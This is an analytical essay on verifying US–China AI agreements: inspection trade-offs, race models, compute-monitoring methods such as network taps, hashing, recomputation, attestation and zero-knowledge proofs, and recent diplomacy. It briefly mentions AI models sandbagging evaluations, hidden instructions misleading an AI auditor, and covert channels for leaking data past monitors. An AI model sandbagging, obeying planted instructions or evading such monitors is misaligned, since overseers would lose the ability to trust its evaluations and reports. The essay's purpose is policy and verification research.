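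A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors search for intermediate-range missiles anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. The 1987 INF Treaty had narrower inspection rules. At one Soviet factory, for instance, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

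Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to hide. Memoirs and Politburo records show that they concluded their armed forces resisted inspection mainly to cover up bureaucratic waste and incompetence. How much monitoring a state will accept therefore depends partly on what its leaders believe they have to hide, and officials who object to inspectors on security grounds may be protecting their own departments.

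Iraq is the most disputed case. In the 1990s, one Iraqi security office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspectors who searched them would also have learned how he was guarded, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA did penetrate the inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

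This account conflicts with the Iraq Survey Group's view that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for that view. Their theory explains the 1990s better than it explains the 2003 invasion, which went ahead even though Iraq had readmitted inspectors.

The three contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off is not to blame for all of it. Coe and Vaynman show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. The rivals also had other reasons to arm, though, and nobody can say how many more treaties they would have signed without this worry. Even where the theory fits, other causes may have contributed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, whereas Vaynman's later work with Volpe also credits the growing difference between missiles and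 space rockets.

### What an AI inspector would learn

Daley applies the theory to an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was doing, without capping AI development.

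National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

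Checking the records would reveal more than compliance. The table combines Daley's examples with some inferences from them.

| Evidence | Use in checking compliance | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and the connections between chips | Whether a site could carry out a large run | How fast the country could mobilise its computing, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Chip use over time | Whether a run passed the threshold | How often a laboratory experiments, and when its next model may be ready |
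| Outages and idle chips | Whether a gap in the records has an innocent cause | How reliable the country's computing is |
| Network traffic and details of the workload | Whether several smaller jobs were really one run | How the laboratory organises its training |
| Sites and their operators | Which data centres the agreement covers | Which ones also do military or intelligence work |

A series of reports could reveal much more than a single one. If a developer's chips ran at full load for 90 days before each of its last three releases, a rival that saw them reach full load again could estimate when the next model would be released. It could refine the estimate with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools, so the host has to consider what those tools might reveal.

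Daley places AI computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers at the same time. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers, facing a similar problem, could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell them apart, but this might have cost their economies too much. Daley's agreement is equally broad, covering every large training run whatever its purpose, but it would cost less because it permits any run that its owner declares.

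The agreement would work only if both governments wanted warning more than they wanted to surprise each other, which depends on neither expecting a lasting lead. The warning would also have to come early, because detecting an illegal training run after the model had been trained and copied would be too late.

### How doubt feeds on itself

Daley's main concern is that the problems of verification make one another worse. The host fears spying, so it restricts access to its records. The rival then has less evidence of compliance, and its legislators and security officials cite the remaining doubt as a reason to demand more access. Those demands make the host more afraid of spying and even less willing to open up.

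AI could speed up this cycle. Software that finds a forbidden training run in scattered data can also extract secrets from the same data. If better software raises *g* from 1.5 to 2.5 in the worked example, the ceiling on monitoring falls from 67% to 40%. If legislators insist on at least a 50% chance of detection, two states that could have made a deal before no longer can.

Better software would leave *g* unchanged if it improved detection as much as spying. Daley measures neither improvement, so his loop describes one way negotiations could fail but gives little evidence of how likely that is. He proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the inspectors collected and kept. He doubts any method could do this perfectly against a determined state.

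*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) explains why some monitoring tools are easier to accept than others. Satellites photograph a country from outside whether or not it has signed a treaty, so using them to check compliance creates no new danger. Tools that need the host's permission are harder to accept, and the host will want what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that both sides can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit works. A fixed camera can meet this standard because its resolution and field of view can be set. Human inspectors are harder to limit because they can look around, and nobody can confirm what they remember even if the host confiscates their notes.

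AI inspection tools do badly by this standard. The host state cannot easily tell what an algorithm might infer from its records, and the inspecting state will not want to explain how its best algorithms work. Explaining a tool may also help the host deceive the inspectors. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had learned secret details of American reconnaissance satellites, and leaders in Congress questioned whether satellites could still verify compliance with SALT II.

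Vaynman predicts that using AI for monitoring would, on balance, make agreements less likely, partly because AI could also help states fake evidence. She had no AI-monitored treaty to test this prediction on. But she expects small commercial satellites to make agreements more likely, because they can watch more places more often and a government can publish their images without exposing its own spy satellites.

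### How much verification is enough?

Technical measurements cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Engineers can measure what a sensor detects and how often it raises a false alarm, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, as they did in the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections.

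Suppose tests show that a monitoring system would catch 70% of undeclared training runs within three months. A supporter and an opponent of the treaty could both accept this figure and still disagree about the risk. The supporter could say that few governments would cheat at those odds, while the opponent could say that three in ten runs would still be undetected by then.

Daley's agreement would require governments to decide how large an undeclared run the system must be able to detect, how quickly it must do so, and when several runs in different places count as one. They would also have to decide when better training methods had made the threshold obsolete. Some objections would expose real faults, but others would come from people who opposed any agreement and set technical conditions they knew nobody could meet.

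Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that legislators disagree about how much inspection is enough because inspections expose something valuable. If they didn't, each government could accept as many inspections as the other side's most suspicious legislators wanted. This is a good reply to sceptics who want a treaty they can trust, but it does not deal with opponents who will raise the standard each time negotiators meet it. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic politics can also help, because the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

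Daley suggests that specialists from both countries test monitoring systems together before their governments commit to a standard. An international group of scientists did similar work for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. That took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Does knowing more about a rival calm a race?

Better information might make a race more dangerous even if nobody uses it to spy or attack. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers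 a disaster.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is called enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The table gives the results for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Care taken by the winner | Chance of disaster |
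|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability takes full care, because taking less would add too little to its chance of winning. When both capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a care level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader more than 1 ahead can be completely safe, but close races are common enough to make public knowledge more dangerous on average.

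No government is wholly ignorant of its own AI programme, so the useful comparison for a treaty is between the last two rows. Whether learning about the rival makes the race safer depends on the model's parameters. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from about 56%, when each team knows only its own capability, to about 42%, when each team knows both.

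In a model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, an advantage improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The improvement is large in what they call a decisive race and smaller in others. States that learn they are far apart can take more care, while states that learn they are level may cut corners to compete. Public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster in highly decisive races and lowers it in less decisive ones.

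A state's incentive to cut corners on safety depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two states are level, and each takes enough care to make its AI 90% likely to be safe. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and so a 45% chance of winning safely. One considers taking less care to gain a small advantage, which would make its AI only 80% likely to be safe. If that advantage guarantees victory, its chance of winning safely rises to 80%. If the advantage raises its chance of winning only to 55%, its chance of winning safely falls to 44%, and it has no reason to cut corners.

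Both models assume that being careful slows development and that a disaster harms everyone. Neither includes a treaty, or lets a state respond when it catches its rival cheating. The models therefore give more reason to avoid publishing how capable each side is than to avoid checking whether each side has kept a promise. Daley's agreement would involve some publishing and some checking. If American and Chinese developers are nearly level and leaders think a small lead would be decisive, its declarations could increase the pressure to cut corners unless the two governments also agreed on safety.

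### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) dangerous. AGI is AI that can reason and plan across many fields. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, fears a long period in which governments know AGI is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. She argues that faster development could shorten this period, provided that the main governments and companies can see one another's progress. Once AGI arrives, it might also help leaders simulate a crisis and understand how a rival would interpret their actions.

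Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because developers take less care when they hurry. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing, but thinks competition explains part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

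Brundage also thinks speed makes preventive attacks and unintended escalation by machines more likely. Kreps worries about misjudgement too, but she expects that making progress more visible would reduce it.

Brundage and Kreps disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On her estimate, halving that time would still leave seven to 15 years of ambiguity, which weakens the case for hurrying.

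Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race may discourage. She acknowledges that a state could lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival stays silent, and she conjectures that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Brundage wants common safety standards, outside checks and rewards for compliance, so both would welcome more transparency, but they differ over whether governments can have it while they race. If the race models are right, the same disclosure could reduce the risk of war through misjudgement but increase the risk of an accident through carelessness.

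### Objections in Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency is harder on the weaker side. The physicist Li Bin argued in *China and Nuclear Transparency* (2003) that uncertainty about the size of China's small nuclear force helped to protect it, because an attacker that destroyed every missile it knew about could not be sure that none remained. The Chinese government has told meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that transparency must not reduce any country's security and should take account of countries' different circumstances. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small, though he is referring to South Asia and the Middle East.

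The argument applies only partly to AI, since uncertainty about how many data centres a state has does not deter an attack. China has a more direct reason to withhold information about its chips, which is that American officials could use a full list of them to tighten export controls. The list would show how well the controls were working, how many chips smugglers had brought in, and how far Chinese-made chips had replaced American ones. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI.

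China would gain something in return, because a government that is behind has more to learn from inspections, and this worries Americans. In its 1951 report, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which Soviet spies then knew little. In AI, much of the American lead may consist of training methods, which an inspector could remember and take home. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories protected such secrets so poorly that they could lose their advantage.

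If Chinese hackers can already steal these methods, inspections would expose less than their opponents fear. Brundage reports that leading developers were years away from reliably stopping the most capable state attackers. But a government trying to close those gaps will be reluctant to give a rival another way in. Brundage thinks Washington and Beijing might still agree on minimum security standards for the strongest models, since neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal them.

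The size of a state's lead can also be sensitive. A state that knows it is far ahead may be able to take more care, but a rival that learns this has more reason to sabotage the leader's programme.

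## How could declared AI work be checked without exposing its secrets?

Because inspecting a nuclear warhead closely can reveal its design, engineers developed the information barrier, a device that takes a measurement and shows only the conclusion. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites one called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings on simple, inspectable hardware and gives inspectors only a pass or fail result. Several research groups now hope to build an equivalent for AI that would let a rival confirm what a data centre had been doing without seeing the model, data or code.

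### One training run, from chips to verdict

Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and must declare all large runs below that limit. An American developer declares a run on 20,000 chips for 90 days. At the rate in the earlier examples, it would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the limit. Chinese inspectors want to know whether the chips did this work and no other. The inspection described here mostly follows a design by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, who published it as a working draft to invite criticism.

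The developer registers the serial number of every chip, and inspectors compare the list with what they find in the racks. MIRI thinks governments could start almost immediately, because such counts require access rather than new technology. Between visits, the chips could answer timed signals to show that they had not moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes these location checks for enforcing American export controls, which would also let governments test them before they were needed for a treaty.

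The inspectors then trace the cables to make sure everything entering or leaving the cluster passes through links they can monitor. They also look for other ways out, since a cheat could send data by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below about a thousand bits a second, but not to close them completely. At that rate, roughly a gigabyte could leak out over 90 days. That is enough for the written results of a secret experiment, but not for a model of 500 billion numbers, which takes up 500 gigabytes at one byte per number.

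On each monitored link, a splitter copies the light in the optical fibre to a network tap. Meters record the power supplied, which should be about 20 megawatts during training. If the chips draw that much for 90 days and the declared run accounts for only 70 of them, the inspectors will ask about the other 20 days.

The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Changing a single digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The data stays with the developer, and the inspectors receive only the hashes, without even an encrypted copy of the traffic. This commits the developer to a record that the inspectors have not seen, because any data the developer altered later would no longer match its hash. The developer also receives a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can recompute the hashes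 and confirm that no secrets went out with them.

Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre, where three small computer clusters repeat the computation. The developer's side trusts one cluster, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides see it.

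A check can fail in several ways. If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the developer has broken the rules of the inspection. If the data match but the computation gives a different result from the one recorded, the record may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree with one another, the check gives no verdict, and the governments must find out which cluster is at fault.

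The inspectors also interview engineers about the run and ask whether anyone used the chips for something else. Their answers could expose work that the equipment missed.

| Step | What it can show | What it reveals | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and count chips | The site holds the chips on the list | Size and make-up of the cluster | Yes, if the host admits inspectors |
| Inspect the site | Traffic has no easy way round the monitored links | Layout and security of the building | Partly; defences against hidden channels need development |
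| Record traffic and power | When the chips were busy, and roughly how hard they worked | Timing of the developer's work | Partly; stock exchanges use network taps, but a treaty needs versions that resist a hostile state |
| Commit to the record | The developer has not changed its data since | Little beyond the amount of traffic | The mathematics works; the secure device is still a design |
| Recompute samples | The recorded work produced the recorded result | Pass or fail, if the room is secure | Only in small demonstrations |
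| Interview staff | Whether people's accounts agree | Names, roles and anything that slips out | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

### Why repeating a computation is difficult

*SciCheck* (2026) proposes that inspectors examine snapshots of the model saved during training and judge whether an honest run could have produced them. This judgement may sometimes fail an honest developer or pass a cheat. But inspectors cannot simply train the model again and compare because, as the paper explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different, equally valid models.

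Another approach is to start from a saved snapshot of the model, repeat the next short stretch of training on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as still needing research and development.

Rerunning even a short stretch of the work may not give exactly the same result, because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips do huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can vary between runs.

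Inspectors who recompute a developer's work could accept small differences between the two results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes this approach in a system that lets a cloud company's customers check the further training of a model by recomputing blocks of it. But a dishonest developer could hide messages in the differences that inspectors ignore. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya tries to remove the need to accept any differences. If the developer records its hardware, its software and how many requests the chips handled together, another computer can reproduce the rounding exactly, so the check is pass or fail. He demonstrated this on a small model producing answers, which is a much easier test than a frontier training run on thousands of chips.

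### Attestation and zero-knowledge proof

Recomputation takes time and needs a secure room. A quicker method is attestation, a tamper-evident record, often cryptographic, of what a chip or system has done. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it hashes its software and signs the hash with the key. Anyone who checks the signature can conclude that the chip is running the approved software, provided nobody has stolen the key.

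Cloud companies already sell this kind of check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software. But Microsoft's customers have to trust the chip's maker, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chipmaker. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to find the change. He advises against trying to build AI chips that both rivals can trust.

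A state could also use its physical access to its own data centres to sign false records. In 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment on its memory to recover the keys that leading processors use to sign attestations.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust a chip. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that such a proof lets someone check a claim about hidden data without learning anything else about the data. In a traditional illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who can see colours then tells him whether he swapped them. If the friend is right 20 times in a row, the man is convinced that the balls differ, because a guesser would have less than a one-in-a-million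 chance of doing that, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A developer could similarly prove that a hidden model had produced a certain result.

The main drawback is computing time. Cankaya reports that proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took about 13 minutes on a single Nvidia A100, a chip that could do the processing itself in under a second. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expect this to limit such proofs to fairly narrow uses for now. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time by checking a few random parts of a computation and accepting an approximate guarantee. It also notes that slower proofs may be tolerable for training, which happens much less often than everyday use.

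Some claims do not fit this method well. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers cases where checking an answer needs outside evidence, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Checking a claim that a model could not help someone make a weapon would probably need such evidence, because experts would have to judge the model's answers.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose 2% of the recorded segments of the training run are false. If inspectors check 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 200 checks it is 98%. The total number of segments hardly affects the result, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one. But Cankaya calculates that if only 0.1% of the record is false, 100 checks have less than a 10% chance of finding a false segment, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

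In this run, 2% of the computing is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of what was used to train DeepSeek's V3. Missing that much would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but that amount alone would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking. If each segment covers a hundredth of a day, a trusted cluster of 500 chips would need 40 days to repeat 100 of them. If the segments were a hundred times shorter, repeating 100 would take about ten hours and still have an 87% chance of catching the cheat.

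These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false segment they test. If they recognise only half, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching one. Honest faults can also cause false alarms. If one true segment in 10,000 fails to reproduce, and inspectors check 100 segments a week at each of 50 sites, they will get about 26 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the two governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failure until they can determine whether it was a fault or cheating. Otherwise, a cheating state can always blame its machines, or an innocent state may be accused over a broken chip.

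A developer could also hide work without falsifying any segment. Suppose its chips could have reached 50% of their rated speed on the declared run, but it reports 40% and uses the spare capacity for something else. That would give it about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times what was used to train V3. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast the declared program should have run and whether the power readings are consistent with it.

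Sampling cannot detect chips outside the record, because inspectors draw their sample from hashes made at the monitored links, and a secret cluster in another building would not produce any. Even if they repeated every segment of the declared run and found no fault, they would not learn whether such a cluster existed.

### Two assessments of the whole system

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Brundage and three colleagues, combines these methods with others in six layers. The team interviewed 18 experts and considered only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

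| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed record of what chips did | States may not trust the supplier; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A check of the data passing between chips against the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate trusted clusters and has unsolved technical problems |
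| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and interception | Third parties find it hard to confirm |

Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own. The three that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on open problems, such as confirming from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the job its owner claimed.

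As with searches for a secret programme, several weak checks make a strong system only if they fail for different reasons. The whistleblower programme and the interviews would both fail if a state's staff stayed loyal, and the taps and meters might both fail if the state fooled the inspectors who installed them.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack and colleagues for an Oxford research group, deliberately makes the problem harder. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better methods will quickly raise what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

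On those assumptions, Harack and colleagues find that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint project, as well as transfers of chips or knowledge if the giver accepts the risk of misuse. Nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but the team thinks five years of serious effort would make this possible. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after that.

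Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes, one using the security features in AI chips already on sale and the other adding new monitoring hardware to data-centre networks. In both, a developer commits to its records with hashes and later submits the data to a neutral data centre that the rival states have built and guarded together. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips could take as little as several months to design, build and install, partly because older factories could make them under joint supervision. New features inside AI chips would take years to spread, and rivals might never be able to prove them free of hidden functions. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since they also say the difficulty, cost and time of installing network hardware at scale are uncertain.

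The two studies agree that states should combine methods and that monitoring devices can be added to existing chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable for an agreement to rest on, whereas Baker and colleagues, in the RAND paper, use it for three of their six layers. The Oxford report also tries to cover small sites, which the RAND paper leaves out.

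Researchers also disagree about where the checking should happen. A neutral data centre needs only one set of guards, but developers have to send their secrets there. Cankaya prefers a sealed room in each developer's building, which keeps the data on site but means protecting many more rooms. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would each do their own verification, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's conclusion.

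Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want chips to prevent violations as well as record them. In a design called flexHEG, a secure processor beside each AI chip would block forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed size, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. A group of governments could change the rules by agreement. Blocking work on the chip would remove the delay between detecting a breach and stopping it, but a government would have to give foreigners a say over whether its data centres worked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a related idea, in which a large run could start only after every party had signed its approval. Nobody has settled, for instance, what should happen if one party doesn't answer.

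### What engineers have built so far

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all of a cluster's traffic. Processors from rival states would check each other's hashes, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The gateway would not determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

The British engineering company Amodo Design has run early tests of memory wiping. An inspector fills a computer's memory with random data and then requests random pieces of it. If the computer returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates that wiping the main memory of a few hundred chips and their servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take several hours.

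Other projects use AI as the inspector. Cankaya describes one by Hausenloy and Li, in which a language model reads a cluster's power use, temperature and similar data, and judges whether the chips are training a model or running one. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs inside secure hardware, reads private files and answers agreed questions only with true, false, unsure or error. The system limits the number of questions, so a hostile questioner could extract at most about 80 bits per session, roughly enough to store a ten-letter word.

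At that rate, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about 50 billion sessions. But a secret can be as small as a single bit, such as whether the army uses a particular data centre, so negotiators would have to vet the questions as well as count them. The auditor also depends on a kind of secure hardware from which researchers have extracted keys, and hidden instructions in the files might mislead it.

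### How much computing, how able a model, and what for?

These methods are better at establishing how much computing took place and which program ran than at establishing what the finished model can do. Secure hardware could confirm that the tested model was the one the developer actually used, which would stop the developer from submitting a weaker one, but the test itself might still be poor. MIRI says that AI abilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them, and Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the open problems.

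Inspectors would also want to keep their tests secret so a developer could not train a model to pass them. The developer would then have to give an unknown program access to its model and trust that the program was only a test. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a secret test does what its owner says.

Looking inside the model is not yet an alternative. Fujimoto and Benz judge that research on how models work internally is too immature to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Even if scores were reliable, Baker and colleagues point out, a state could prove that its model scored below an agreed limit without anyone knowing whether that limit made the world safer.

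Military use is the hardest to check, because the same model can serve civilians and soldiers without further training. An inspector or a sealed auditor would have to read what officers asked the model to tell the two uses apart. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest exploring verified computers in containers that an army could move to secret locations. A drone carries its chips away from any monitored building, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

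### The "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose changing military AI to make it easier to recognise. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they imagine a cartel of leading states and companies that would give military systems features that civilian ones lack. These could be a cryptographic mark in the software, special chips, separate networks, or reasoning that a person can follow. Members would audit one another's military systems for these features, and would offer other countries military AI or security guarantees on the condition that they adopt the features too.

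They model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose main members agreed on rules for their own nuclear exports and imposed stricter ones on outsiders. They argue that governments would join because a weapon that rivals can recognise helps deter them and can be limited later if it becomes too dangerous or expensive. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

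The volume's editors welcome the proposal because it replaces an intractable technical problem with a political one, but much of the technical problem would remain. Although a mark shows that a system is military, a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off, and its rival could find out only by examining unmarked systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse such intrusive inspection. Missile silos were a better marker because a state could not quickly convert one into a space-launch centre.

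Armies would also have reasons to resist. Commercial models improve quickly, and a separate military line might cost more and fall behind. An army can adapt an open-weight model without its developer's help, as the makers of ChatBIT did. The chemical companies are an imperfect precedent because governments had already negotiated a treaty that provided for inspectors. Their case explains why companies might follow an agreement between rivals, but not how the rivals would reach one.

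Vaynman and Volpe set three conditions: any secret advantage from cheating must be small and short-lived, the first state to build AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries, and the rules must not expose company secrets that would weaken a member's wider position. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance would reject the first two. The proposal is more promising for large equipment such as autonomous warships, if members could agree on a distinctive hull or sensor that is visible to rivals from outside and expensive to remove.

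## What have the United States and China agreed, and can any of it be checked?

Since November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China have made a few short commitments about AI, mostly to talk to each other and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. As far as either government has disclosed, none of these commitments includes a way to check it. The two governments have not adopted any of the inspection methods that engineers are developing.

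### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so China's agreement was what was new.

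In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's country. Neither could check that promise, and missile crews can change a target in minutes. Robert Daly, a China specialist at the Wilson Center, mistakenly called the later agreement between Biden and Xi the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries, in the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*.

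Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said there that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol, and that they could talk about this because the United States was in the lead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). In September, during trade negotiations in the United States, officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

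Xi visited Washington later that month. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. Its foreign ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but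 offers few results*, KJZZ, 2026).

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The main English-language reports of the summit mention only what the presidents discussed, so the governments may be counting that conversation as the exchange.

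### What each government put in writing

The U.S. and Chinese texts from September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. The White House text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the exchange "in" November.

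The name could matter more than the date. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but if American officials adopted the specialists' narrower meaning, they could argue that the channel did not cover an incident involving an ordinary AI agent. Neither text defines an incident. The White House document also does not name the agencies that will run the channel, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 pointed out in September.

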